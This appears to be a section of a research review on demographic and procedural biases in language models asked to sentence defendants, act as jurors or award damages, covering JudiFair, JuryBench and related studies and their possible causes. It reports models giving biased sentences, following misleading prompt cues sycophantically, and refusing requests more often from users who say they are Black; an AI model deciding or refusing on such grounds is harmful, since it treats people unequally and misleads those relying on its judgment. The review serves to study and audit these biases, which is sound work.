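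Among the defendant's other attributes, only political background has an effect comparable to that of wealth. It affects the sentence in eight of the twelve models, and seven of these give a longer sentence to a member of the Communist Party or of a minor party than to a common citizen. LFM 7B is again the exception. As with wealth, the defendant with the higher status usually receives the longer sentence.

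The evidence of bias based on household registration is weaker than the paper's main text implies. Hu and colleagues write that when this label matters, it tends to increase the sentence, in line with research on how Chinese courts treat rural migrants. But four of the twelve models change the sentence when the defendant is registered in another province, and they differ in direction. GLM 4 and Phi 4 increase it by about 1%, while Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 3 reduce it by about 2%.

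Judging by these results, a new model will probably give a defendant without savings a slightly shorter term than one with a million yuan. Auditors can't predict whether it will give a woman a longer or a shorter term than a man, so they have to measure this for each model, and again when the supplier replaces it.

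## Court procedure, case framing and other non-demographic attributes

The level of the court has the most consistent effect of any attribute in JudiFair. China has primary, intermediate and higher people's courts, with the Supreme People's Court above them. Ten of the eleven models with complete lists of significant results give longer sentences when a higher court hears the case instead of a primary one. The increase ranges from 1.6% in Mistral Small 3 to 9.5% in Llama 3.1 8B, with a median of about 4%.

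The other four models probably also give longer sentences in a higher court. The incomplete list for Amazon's Nova Micro includes this effect. For Nova Lite, Gemini Flash 1.5 8B and LFM 40B MoE, Hu and colleagues list only prediction errors for this label. These errors grow by 1.7, 1.7 and 7.2 months respectively in a higher court, which usually indicates a longer sentence. LFM 7B may therefore be the only one of the 15 models whose sentences don't depend on the court's level.

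Eight of the ten models also give longer sentences in an intermediate court than in a primary one, and six of those eight give even longer sentences in a higher court. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gives sentences about 5% longer in an intermediate court and 9.5% longer in a higher one than in a primary court. Such a regular pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that the models treat the court's level as a measure of how serious the case is.

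The second strong procedural effect comes from compulsory measures, the Chinese legal term for restrictions on a suspect's liberty before trial. When the file mentions them, seven of the eleven models lengthen the sentence by 2% to 10%, with a median of about 6%. DeepSeek R1 32B shortens it by 4.5%. The effect is about as large and as common as that of the defendant's wealth. Compulsory measures include both bail and arrest, and the trigger sentence doesn't specify which one applied, so detention alone might have a larger effect.

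The table converts the main procedural and crime-setting results for the eleven models into changes to a three-year sentence.

| The file states | Compared with | Longer sentence | Shorter sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher court | Primary court | 10 models (0.6 to 3.5 months) | None |
| Compulsory measures before trial | No such measures | 7 models (0.8 to 3.7 months) | 1 model (1.7 months) |
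| Defendant asked to replace a judge | No request | None | 6 models (1.1 to 3.5 months) |
| Long proceedings | Short proceedings | 5 models (0.7 to 3.3 months) | 1 model (1.3 months) |
| Rural court | Urban court | None | 5 models (0.6 to 1.7 months) |
| Online broadcast of the trial | No broadcast | 4 models (0.6 to 3.3 months) | None |
| Referral to the judicial committee | No referral | 3 models (1.3 to 3.0 months) | None |
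| Crime in the afternoon | Morning | None | 3 models (0.6 to 1.0 months) |
| Crime in a rural area | Urban area | 2 models (0.6 to 2.8 months) | 1 model (1.2 months) |
| Crime in summer, autumn or winter | Spring | 1 model (0.6 to 0.7 months) | 1 model (0.6 months) |

All six models that react to a defendant's request for a different judge reduce the sentence, although a judge might be expected to resent the request. The two Qwen2.5 models reduce it by about 9%. These results need some caution because the published text for the recusal label repeats the two sentences about the length of the proceedings. If the researchers had used that text in the experiment, the recusal and duration effects would be the same size in every model. In Qwen2.5 72B, however, the recusal effect is 9% and the duration effect is 2%, so the mistake is probably only in the documentation.

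The season of the crime has no detectable effect. Including Gemini Flash 1.5 8B, whose list is complete for these labels, twelve models produced 36 contrasts for the season. Four are significant, and chance alone would produce three or four. There is slightly stronger evidence for an effect of the hour, with three significant results where chance would produce one. But the test compares 9 a.m. with 3 p.m., so it can't show whether models produce harsher punishments for night-time crimes. These effects are weak even though the prompt instructs the model to give the stated season or hour precedence over the rest of the file.

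### Whether court level and detention are irrelevant

In real cases, court level and pre-trial detention are related to the seriousness of the crime. Chinese intermediate courts try cases that could lead to life imprisonment or death, and higher courts try major cases that affect a whole province. One condition for arresting a suspect is that they could face a prison sentence. Someone who knew only that a higher court had heard a case would be right to predict a long sentence. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this association from judicial documents.

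The models, however, are given much more than the court's level. The file describes what the defendant did, and a theft of 5,000 yuan is the same size in any court. A model that has already taken the amount into account and then adds two months for the higher court is counting seriousness twice. The higher court could indicate that the file leaves out something worse, but the prompt instructs the model to treat unmentioned sentencing factors as absent.

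A model could also take "higher court" to mean that the case is on appeal. That wouldn't justify a longer sentence either, because Chinese courts cannot increase the punishment when only the defendant has appealed.

Several other labels fit the idea that models respond to signs that a case is serious. Courts refer difficult or major cases to their judicial committees, and a referral lengthens the sentence in all three models that react to it. Long proceedings usually lengthen the sentence too. Two models shorten it when the court announces its judgment immediately, as it might in a simple case. The main exception is whether a panel or a single judge hears the case. A panel should be a strong sign of seriousness, because single judges in China handle the simpler criminal cases, but only Gemini Flash 1.5 lengthens the sentence for a panel, and only by 1.3%.

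Court level has some legal relevance for the most serious crimes. A primary court can't try a case that calls for life imprisonment, so naming a primary court in a murder file implies that a fixed term is enough. Hu and colleagues report no excluded cases in their test of court level. Their main regression also leaves out life and death sentences, so it would miss a model that raised a sentence from fifteen years to life when the file named a higher court. Repeating the test only on minor thefts would avoid both problems.

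Excluding court level and compulsory measures would lower the share of significant non-demographic results from 37% to 31%, compared with 45% for demographic labels, and make the claim that demographic attributes cause more bias look stronger. But an association with serious crime is a poor reason for excluding a label. Men commit more serious violence than women, yet few people would accept this as a reason for giving a man a longer sentence than a woman for the same assault. Anyone who excuses the court-level effect because it reflects real patterns would also have to excuse some demographic effects.

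In ordinary cases, both labels therefore remain extra-legal. The effect of compulsory measures seems more worrying. A defendant detained for months before trial would receive a longer sentence partly because of that detention, and a prosecutor's early decision to seek it would influence the final punishment.

### Sympathy, prestige and public opinion

Some experiments add a short procedural label to an otherwise unchanged case file. Others change how the case presents the people involved, or add pressure from outside the court.

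Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal and found that precedent influenced its decisions, while a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant had little effect. The federal judges who had decided the same appeal were influenced by the portrayal but not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like these judges, but none worked. These results are good evidence that a model can ignore an emotional portrayal when the question is mainly one of law. They are weaker evidence about sentencing, where judges have more discretion and the prompt may contain no precedent to follow.

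*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared five models' answers with published results for people. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking). Liu sent each version of a short invented case to each model until the model had given ten valid answers or failed too often within 30 attempts.

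One test measured the "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to think better of people because someone has harmed them. A student called Lucia lends a classmate her iPad, and the classmate either returns it or breaks it. Lucia behaves identically in both versions, but all five models rated her moral character higher when the classmate broke the iPad. The difference was 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 for people. This effect could influence sentencing if harming a more virtuous victim seems worse, but the test did not include any sentencing decisions.

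Liu also found no penalty for an assault victim who had first consented to intimacy and then withdrawn her consent. Only the two ChatGPT models answered the versions with and without earlier consent, and they gave the victim the maximum of nine points in both, so a small penalty might not have shown in the scores.

The defendant company's prestige had a much larger effect. In an employment discrimination case, every model awarded more compensation against a prestigious firm than against an ordinary one. The awards were 1.6 to 3.1 times as high, compared with three times in the human benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its average award from $24.3 million to $74.5 million. Part of this difference could be legitimate, because employees of a prestigious firm may lose higher salaries, and American courts can consider a defendant's wealth when they award punitive damages.

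The results for a person's occupation, a demographic attribute, were less consistent. Liu described an embezzler who stole from patients as either a doctor or a receptionist. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor a sentence about 13 months longer. The other three models that answered gave the doctor anywhere from three months less to two months more, while people gave high-status defendants about eight months more. Even a clear difference would be hard to call bias, since a doctor who steals from patients arguably commits a worse breach of trust.

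Liu's last comparison changed the university of an expert witness who testified that the defendant was mentally fit for trial. Models rated a death sentence as 0.1 to 0.6 points more likely on a ten-point scale when the expert came from Ohio State instead of Yale. Individual ratings ranged from 3 to 9, so ten answers per version are far too few to distinguish such differences from zero. Each comparison also uses a single story, so another discrimination case might produce a different ratio.

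Public opinion is easier to classify as a source of bias, since a court should not award more wages because people online are angry. Xie and colleagues tested its influence on 10,000 Chinese labour judgments from 2019 to 2021. They collected 309,642 comments about working conditions from the video platform Douyin, sorted them by topic and trained a classifier to identify negative ones. Depending on the topic, 74% to 86% of the comments were negative.

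Five models calculated the compensation owed in each case, with instructions to apply labour law and ignore outside influences. They then repeated the calculation with statistics on five topics, including the number of comments and the share that were negative. The table shows the average award as a multiple of what the real court ordered.

| Model | Without public opinion | With public opinion |
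|---|---|---|
| Farui-plus | 1.85 | 3.87 |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 2.26 | 2.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.82 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.52 | 1.78 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 1.40 | 1.48 |

All five models awarded too much at first and even more under pressure. The largest increase came from Farui-plus, Alibaba's model for legal work, so specialised legal training doesn't guarantee resistance to this kind of pressure. The distortion was greater for low-skilled occupations, which shows that a non-demographic influence can affect some groups more than others.

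The size of the increase is uncertain for two reasons. First, the opinion data replaced the original judicial instructions, so some of the change may come from no longer telling the model to follow labour law strictly. Testing the new instructions with neutral statistics would separate this effect from that of the opinion data. Second, averages of ratios are sensitive to a few extreme cases. Another of the study's measures divides the error after the change by the error before it, and its averages range from 62 to 560. If a court awarded 10,000 yuan and a model awarded 10,001 and then 12,000, this measure would be 2,000, although the model's award rose by only a fifth.

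### Race and status compared with accusers and delay

An experiment can compare demographic and non-demographic attributes directly only if it varies both in the same case. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) did this with an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial. The defendant was Black or White, and either a landscaper or a dentist. He had one accuser or five, and the report came 5, 20 or 35 years after the alleged assault. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged each of the 24 resulting versions 32 times.

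The researchers measured the effects as odds ratios. The odds of a conviction are the probability of conviction divided by the probability of acquittal. An odds ratio of 2 means that a change doubles those odds.

| Change | Odds ratio for a guilty verdict |
|---|---|
| Five accusers instead of one | 18.16 |
| Report after 5 years instead of 35 | 1.60 |
| White defendant instead of Black | 1.58 |
| Dentist instead of landscaper | 1.25 |

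The number of accusers had by far the largest effect, with an odds ratio of 18. Given the models' overall conviction rate of 21%, this corresponds to a conviction rate of roughly 3% with one accuser and 39% with five. The odds ratio for race corresponds to conviction rates of about 18% for Black defendants and 24% for White defendants.

However, the number of accusers may be legally relevant. Courts often restrict evidence of other accusations because jurors may convict a man for his character instead of the act he is charged with. Sun and colleagues regard the models' response as this kind of fallacy. But if five people who don't know each other make similar accusations, they are less likely to all be lying or mistaken. Once a judge has admitted such evidence, a juror may be entitled to give it considerable weight.

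The models' other answers suggest that they used the accusations partly as evidence. Before giving a verdict, they rated the accuser's credibility and how likely the defendant was to commit sexual assault in other situations. Both ratings were higher when there were five accusers, and both statistically accounted for part of the increase in the estimated probability of guilt. The credibility rating is a judgement about evidence, but the rating of the defendant is close to the reasoning about character that courts try to prevent.

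Delay also affects the evidence, because memories fade. The models rated the accuser's memory as weaker after a longer delay, and this explained part of the effect. Delay had no robust effect on the jurors in the original experiment, so the models were stricter about old memories than the jurors were.

The experiment therefore compares two demographic facts that should have no influence with two non-demographic facts that may have some. The large odds ratio for accusers doesn't show that non-demographic attributes cause more bias. To test that, the researchers would have needed a non-demographic fact with no bearing on guilt, such as which floor of the courthouse the trial was on. Race had a large influence for a fact that should have none, about as much as a 30-year difference in delay.

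The preliminary questions might have affected the verdicts. One asked how worried the model was about appearing racist, which draws attention to the defendant's race. But a pilot with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run before the researchers added these questions, also found a bias against White defendants and a strong effect of multiple accusers. The models also differed considerably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost the same probability of guilt in every version, whereas the number of accusers affected o1 most strongly.

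### Emotional statements and the backgrounds of jurors

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) used a much larger set of cases and newer models. Its benchmark, JuryBench, contains 500 invented American criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases to be controversial, and a practising lawyer checked them. Each case has two possible defendants, one who matches a common stereotype, such as a poor Black woman, and one who contradicts it, such as a rich and educated Black woman. The alleged crime and the evidence are the same for both.

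Each defendant appears with and without a courtroom statement of about 15 sentences, which may express remorse, appeal to the jury's sympathy or offer a legal justification. Twenty models play twelve jurors each, with political views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although multiplying the numbers in the design gives 480,000.

The models choose a verdict from a list of charges, and an expert's scale converts it into a severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15. The effect of a defendant's statement is the severity without it minus the severity with it, so a positive number means the statement helped. The average effect was negative in 15 of the 20 models and ranged from 0.55 points in Gemini 3 Flash to −0.59 in Qwen3. Some simulated jurors interpreted remorse as an admission of guilt, and others distrusted a very emotional speech.

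Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed at the same severity. Some of the changes are probably random. GPT-5.4 became more lenient in 8.3% of cases and harsher in 8.8%, which is roughly what one would expect if it occasionally changed its answers to difficult cases at random. Wu doesn't report how often verdicts changed when a model received the same prompt twice.

To find out which features of the statement and the people mattered most, Wu estimated this regression for each model:

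$$\text{Effect of statement}=\alpha+\beta_1 z(p)+\beta_2 z(q)+\beta_3 z(M)$$

Here $p$ is the emotional force of the statement and $q$ is the strength of its remorse, both on an expert's scale from 1 to 5. $M$ is the fit between the backgrounds of the defendant and the juror, and $z$ puts all three on a common scale. Wu calculates $M$ by multiplying the juror's political score by a score for whether the defendant's background appeals more to conservatives or liberals, both from −5 to 5. A juror at 4 and a defendant at 3 have a fit of 12, while the same juror and a defendant at −3 have a fit of −12.

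Background fit, the demographic factor, had the strongest and most consistent effect of the three. A better fit made the statement more helpful in a large majority of models, and no model showed a significant opposite effect. Emotion and remorse helped in some models and did harm in others.

The regression explains only how verdicts changed after a statement, but the verdicts before any statement also depended on background. In nearly every model, jurors were more lenient towards the stereotyped defendant than towards the other one when they shared the stereotyped defendant's political leaning, and harsher when they had the opposite leaning. Conservative jurors also chose more severe verdicts than liberal ones, with or without a statement.

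These results are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because the models were playing roles. Wu gave each one a juror's personal history and told it, "Your role background may affect your decision." A model that follows this instruction will judge a conservative businessman differently when playing a liberal activist than when playing a conservative shopkeeper. This shows that a model can imitate a partisan juror, but the same model might not favour anybody when told to act as an impartial judge.

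The estimates for background fit are also less certain than Wu's significance tests imply. The same twelve jurors decide all 500 cases, so their decisions aren't independent observations. When Wu added combinations of the three factors to the regression, the coefficient for background fit stayed positive in 18 of the 20 models but was significant in only four. The added terms are strongly correlated with the original ones, which makes every coefficient less precise.

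A statement can also contain legally relevant facts. In one case, a woman charged over a murder weapon explained that she had wanted to protect her family from retaliation, and a Gemini 3 Flash juror then acquitted her. The juror may have accepted a defence it hadn't considered before, as a good juror should be open to doing. To isolate the effect of emotion, Wu would need two statements with the same factual claims, one calm and one distressed. Wu could then test whether the defendant's background still mattered more than the statement's tone by having the same models decide these cases as impartial judges without a political history.

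## Why personal attributes may shift a model's judgment

A defendant's ethnicity could affect the sentence a model gives for at least four reasons. The model may have learned the connection from past judgments, or from stereotypes in ordinary text. Its safety training may have taught it to favour certain groups. Or it may treat any fact in the case file as relevant because someone chose to include it. Several of these reasons could apply to the same model, and they may differ between attributes, such as wealth and sexual orientation.

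Hu and colleagues didn't design JudiFair to separate these causes, but it helps to do so because it assigns the same characteristics to defendants, victims, lawyers and judges. A model prejudiced against a group should give harsher sentences when the defendant belongs to that group and lighter ones when the victim does. A model that favours the group should do the reverse. If a model reacts to the mention of the group itself, the sentence may move in the same direction whichever of these people belongs to it.

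### Patterns in past judgments

Language models first learn to predict the next word in huge collections of text, which may include court judgments. If judgments end in long prison terms more often when they mention an ethnic minority, a model predicts them better by giving long terms a higher probability after such a mention. Those probabilities still affect the answer when a researcher later asks the model to act as a judge. The resulting biases should have the same direction as those of human courts and appear only for facts that judgments record.

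A model could learn such a correlation even if no judge treated minorities differently. *Ethnic Disparity in Criminal Sentences in China* (Peng and Tanaka, 2024) analysed all published Chinese verdicts and found that minority defendants receive sentences 6.7% longer than Han defendants. Most of the gap arises because courts are harsher in some places than in others, but part of it remains unexplained. A model that learned only the overall pattern might add months to a minority defendant's sentence because of ethnicity itself.

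Criminologists often explain disparities between defendants with **focal concerns theory**. According to this theory, judges consider how blameworthy and dangerous an offender is, and what practical effects a sentence would have, for example on the offender's children or an overcrowded prison. Judges seldom have the time or information to settle these questions, so they partly rely on stereotypes about sex, age or ethnicity. A judge who expects women to reoffend less may give a woman a shorter sentence without being hostile to men.

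*Ethnic Disparity in Chinese Theft Sentencing* (Peng and Cheng, 2022) argues that the theory doesn't fully apply in China, where concern with social control can lead judges to favour minorities to win their obedience. In 22,902 theft cases from the country's five autonomous regions, the larger minorities that matter most politically received lighter sentences.

*Ethnic Discrimination in Criminal Sentencing in China* (Hou and Truex, 2022) found that minority defendants in Yunnan province get sentences about 2.1 to 7.5 months longer than Han defendants for similar drug crimes. Across all provinces, the bias is largest against groups that are heavily involved in the drug trade. An earlier talk by Hou, summarised by Penn's Center for the Study of Contemporary China in *Ethnic Bias in the Chinese Local Courts?*, reported harsher drug sentences for minorities in Yunnan and Guangxi, no difference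 in Guangdong, and lighter sentences in Sichuan. A 1984 national policy that favours minority defendants may be one reason for the leniency in Sichuan. According to Dui Hua, which researches human rights in China, the government has not repealed this policy, but scholars disagree about how far courts follow it.

Evidence on human sentencing links minority ethnicity to shorter sentences for theft and longer ones for drug offences. The shorter sentences that six JudiFair models give minority defendants could be a copy of the leniency in theft cases. Hu and colleagues could test this without new queries by estimating the ethnicity effect separately for theft and drug offences. A model that had learned from judgments should reproduce both effects.

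For gender and household registration, the models don't consistently follow the human patterns that Hu and colleagues cite. The human studies are also not closely comparable to JudiFair. The gender study examined jurors' decisions in a child sexual abuse case, which is weak evidence about how Chinese judges sentence. The registration study found that Chinese courts were more likely to imprison rural migrants than urban defendants, whereas JudiFair's main regression measures only the length of prison terms.

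Learning from past judgments best explains why court level affects models' decisions, since higher courts do hear more serious cases. It explains leniency towards minorities less well, because three of the six lenient models are from China and three are from elsewhere, even though Chinese developers presumably train their models on more Chinese judgments than other developers do. It can't explain why models react to a judge's savings, which judgments don't record.

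### Accuracy and the number of biased labels

Hu and colleagues also find that models whose sentences are closer to the real ones have more biased labels (p = 0.004). They infer from this correlation that models acquire biases as they learn how real courts sentence.

Differences in noise could produce the same correlation. Suppose that a model's logged sentence is a fixed value plus a random part with standard deviation $\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ tends to move the sentence further from the real one, so the model is less accurate. It also makes bias harder to detect, as a higher temperature does. If a label has two values and the researchers test $n$ cases, the standard error of the label's estimated effect is about

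$$\text{SE}\approx\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

With 1,000 cases, a true effect of 3% and $\sigma=0.2$, the standard error is 0.009, and the audit would find a significant effect 96% of the time. With $\sigma=0.5$, the standard error is 0.022, and the audit would find the effect only 38% of the time. The steadier model would therefore look more accurate and more biased, even though the two models are equally biased.

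A rough check using the published results gives a correlation of −0.70 between a model's average error and its number of biased labels across all 15 models. Much of this comes from LFM 40B MoE, which has by far the largest error, the fewest biased labels, and extremely inconsistent answers. Without that model, the correlation is −0.42 and no longer significant (p ≈ 0.14).

But noise is probably not the whole explanation. DeepSeek R1 32B is almost as inconsistent as LFM 40B MoE, yet it has the smallest average error. Without these two models, the correlation is −0.65 (p ≈ 0.02) among the other 13, whose inconsistency varies much less. That result depends heavily on Phi 4, which is very accurate and has the most biased labels. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.46 (p ≈ 0.13).

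Even a solid link between accuracy and bias wouldn't prove that models copy judges' biases. Most models predict terms that are far too long, so a model can become more accurate by shortening everyone's term. A better test would use the real sentences in LEEC, the source of JudiFair's cases, to estimate how gender and ethnicity affected human judges' decisions. If models learn bias from judgments, these effects in the more accurate models should be closer to those in human judges, in both direction and size.

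### Stereotypes in general text

Half of the models react to the defendant's sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention. They probably learned this from other text, such as news, fiction and online discussions. A stereotype can change a prison sentence only if the model associates the group with a trait, such as dishonesty, and that association affects how many months it gives. There is much stronger evidence that models make such associations than that the associations affect their decisions.

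In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) surveyed people and language models about how society perceives different groups. Both reported more negative stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities, and the models' creative writing also contained such stereotypes.

Newer models don't all share this tendency. *QueerGen* (Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink, 2026) had 14 models complete 3,100 short sentences about, for example, a "gay neighbor", a "heterosexual neighbor" or just a "neighbor". Older models such as BERT, which fill in a missing word, produced the most negative words for people described as queer. Chat models were less negative overall. The closed models, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash families, were generally more balanced. However, the Gemini models chose negative words for people without a label and the most positive ones for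 people with a label such as "heterosexual", while GPT-4o Mini was most positive about people described as queer. If such associations determined sentencing, the direction of the bias would differ between models, as it does in JudiFair.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's associations carry over into its decisions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls the unequal distribution of resources "a direct consequence" of biased representation. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested the link directly using Chilean surnames, some of which are common among the elite.

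Given only a person's surname, eight models first divided 100 probability points between outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. Seven gave significantly more points to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones, and the difference reached 62 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash. The same models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, using identical evidence and changing only the surname. Elite surnames made almost no difference to the scores. In five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

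The correlation between the strength of a model's association and its effect on decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.633). With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the near-zero effects on decisions are more informative. Abdullah X also cites a 2021 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, which compared hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation between the two kinds of measurement.

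Sentencing may be more vulnerable to bias than these decisions. The applicants' files contained clear evidence on four criteria, whereas a judge often has to choose a term from a wide legal range. In earlier work on question answering, stereotypes influenced answers more when the text didn't contain enough evidence. A surname is also a much weaker sign of wealth than a million yuan in savings.

In JudiFair, four of the twelve models react to a victim's sexual orientation, and all four give longer sentences when the victim is gay or bisexual. Two of these, GLM 4 Flash and Phi 4, also give longer sentences when the defendant is gay or bisexual. Hostile stereotypes alone do not easily explain the results for victims, because prejudice that lengthened gay people's sentences should also shorten the sentences of people who harm them.

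### Overcorrection in safety training

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This tuning usually includes examples that discourage insults and discrimination. A model could learn from these examples to favour women or minorities, even though the developers wanted it to ignore gender and ethnicity. If so, base models, which have not been tuned, should have weaker biases, and tuned models should favour mainly the groups that appear in the examples.

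Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model sometimes favoured women and non-white people in high-stakes decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched for hidden biases in seven models' decisions on job applications, loans and university admissions. Every gender or race bias it detected favoured women or minorities, usually by three to five percentage points in hiring. Claude Sonnet 4 also approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. These results are consistent with overcorrection, but the study didn't compare tuned models with base models.

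*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares ten pairs of base and tuned models in hiring decisions. Wang, Shen and Thaler stated the candidates' qualifications and demographic characteristics as separate facts, so they could estimate the weight of each. Their figures imply that base models chose women about 2.6% more often than equally qualified men, and tuned models 13.5% more often. The advantage of Black candidates over White ones rose from 1.9% to 10%, and the disadvantage of disabled candidates grew from about 3.4% to 8.4%.

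The pattern is unlikely to come from imitating human employers, who gave equally qualified Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses in past experiments. Wang and colleagues looked for its source in the safety data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open training data. Among examples that argue for a group's equality, disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This could explain why tuning didn't help disabled candidates, but the comparison covers only three groups in one model's data.

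Tuning also made the models far more responsive to qualifications, whose weights rose by 235% to 352%, compared with 396% for being female and 413% for being Black. Base models had given qualifications almost no weight, so much of the increase in demographic bias may reflect tuned models' greater responsiveness to the candidate's whole profile. In that case, tuning would still be a cause of the bias, but not through excessive anti-discrimination training.

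Other evidence suggests that tuning changes less. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared how much expertise models displayed when the prompt described people from different groups. Tuning generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups mostly unchanged. Gemma 2 9B was an exception, as its tuned version scored lower for White people. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that models whose mortgage decisions look fair still contain information about demographic groups, although the role of tuning is unclear. Safety training may therefore suppress an association in some decisions without removing it.

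In JudiFair, the results for ethnicity fit overcorrection best. Six of the twelve models give minority defendants shorter sentences, seven give longer sentences when the victim is from a minority, and five do both. No model gives shorter sentences when the victim is from a minority. Prejudice against minorities would predict the opposite in both cases. China's policy of leniency could explain the shorter sentences for minority defendants, but not the longer ones for people who harm minority victims.

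The results for wealth only partly fit overcorrection. Most models give poor defendants shorter sentences, as overcorrection would predict, but they also tend to give shorter sentences for crimes against poor victims, when overcorrection would make those sentences longer. The results for sexual orientation are also mixed. Most of the models that react to it are harsher on gay or bisexual defendants, but *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* reports lighter sentences for LGBTQ defendants, which fits overcorrection better.

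Hu and colleagues tested no base models, so none of this is direct evidence about the effect of tuning. Running the same cases on a base model and its tuned version would be simple in principle, but the base model may not follow the answer format. Worked examples in the prompt could fix that, as long as both versions received them.

### Facts that someone chose to state

People usually mention a fact because it matters. A maths problem gives the numbers the pupil needs, and a court file records an earlier conviction because it affects the sentence. A model trained on such text may treat every detail as relevant, including "Judge is a Buddhist". JudiFair's instruction to treat unmentioned sentencing factors as absent could strengthen this tendency.

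Tuning may also strengthen a model's habit of using whatever the prompt contains. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether misleading cues in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, change a model's response. Base models almost never followed the cues, with one partial exception, whereas tuned models often did. A stronger bias in tuned models is therefore compatible with both overcorrection and this habit. Only the direction of the bias can distinguish the two, because there is no reason to expect a general sensitivity to stated facts to favour disadvantaged groups.

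In Abdullah X's tests, Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants lower when given a name, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. The presence of a name seems to have mattered more than the status it suggested. The other seven models showed no such effect after correction for multiple tests. Simulated jurors can also read too much into a statement. Wu found that emotional appeals backfired, possibly because the jurors took them as evidence of guilt or inconsistency.

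The clearest support in JudiFair comes from nationality. Six of the twelve models change the sentence when the defendant is a foreigner, and all six change it in the same direction when the victim is. Five give longer sentences in both cases, and Qwen2.5 7B gives shorter ones. A bias against foreigners, or in their favor, would change the sentence in one direction for a foreign defendant and in the other for a foreign victim. The models may instead treat any mention of a foreigner as a sign of an unusual or serious case.

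The effects of judges' and prosecutors' characteristics also fit this explanation, since these traits shouldn't matter when assessing a defendant. But models don't react to every unusual statement. A foreign defence lawyer would be at least as surprising in a Chinese criminal court as a Buddhist judge, yet the lawyer's nationality has no detectable effect. Sensitivity to unusual facts also doesn't explain why judges' characteristics matter so much more often than those of prosecutors and defence lawyers, since statements about all three are similarly unusual.

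Role-play could explain the difference. The prompt gives the model the role of a judge, and the case file then describes that judge, so the model may imitate how such a person would decide. Nine of the ten models that react to the judge's age give longer sentences when the judge is older. Seven of the eight that distinguish homosexual from heterosexual judges give shorter sentences when the judge is homosexual. Both patterns match the common ideas that older people are more conservative and homosexual people more liberal.

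Experiments that give models a demographic profile partly support this reading. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), models rated texts on qualities such as offensiveness while taking the perspective of a particular group. For every group, the profile moved base models' ratings closer to those of real people from that group. In tuned models, it had the same effect for White people and men but moved the ratings away from those of Black people, Asian people and women. Tuned models thus respond to a profile even when they imitate the group badly.

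A small change to JudiFair's prompt would test the role-play explanation. Researchers could ask the model to predict the sentence a court will impose, and separately ask it to advise a judge whose characteristics are stated in the prompt. If the judge's age mattered much less when the model was only an adviser, role-play would be the likely cause.

### Labels and indirect cues

Every personal characteristic in JudiFair appears as an explicit label. In real files, a reader may have to infer ethnicity from a name, a birthplace or the way a person speaks, and models can respond very differently to such cues than to explicit labels.

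Hofmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that dialect can shift a model's judgment. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans positively when the prompt named their race but negatively judged people who wrote in African American English. The models in the 2024 study were also more likely to recommend that speakers of this dialect be convicted of crimes. Safety training may have corrected how the models respond to a stated race without changing how they respond to the dialect.

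Later work has replicated much of this. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) compared sentences with the same meaning in different varieties of English. Ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative housing-related adjectives than they did standard American English. Standard Nigerian English, which has more prestige in Nigeria, sometimes had the opposite effect. Speakers of the two Nigerian varieties share a nationality and race, so the models were apparently responding to prestige as well as identity.

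In a much smaller experiment, with 15 pairs of sentences, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 rated speakers of African American English as trustworthy less often. The models were also asked whether the speaker was likely to cause trouble, which is closer to what a sentencing judge considers. They answered "unlikely" almost every time for both dialects, so a negative association on one question doesn't guarantee one on another.

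Naming an attribute can bias a model more than hinting at it does. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared naming a person's dialect with showing text written in it. In the test of associations, the two differed significantly in 44 of 60 comparisons, and naming the dialect produced the stronger bias in about 70% of those. Developers may have paid less attention to prejudice against Bavarians than to racism, so safety training might not have reduced the bias that the label produces.

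Haq and Saldías found that the two models they tested refused requests more often when users said they were Black, but hardly ever when users wrote in a dialect. The study didn't involve legal decisions, but it adds to the evidence that stating an identity explicitly can affect a model's behaviour in ways that indirect cues don't.

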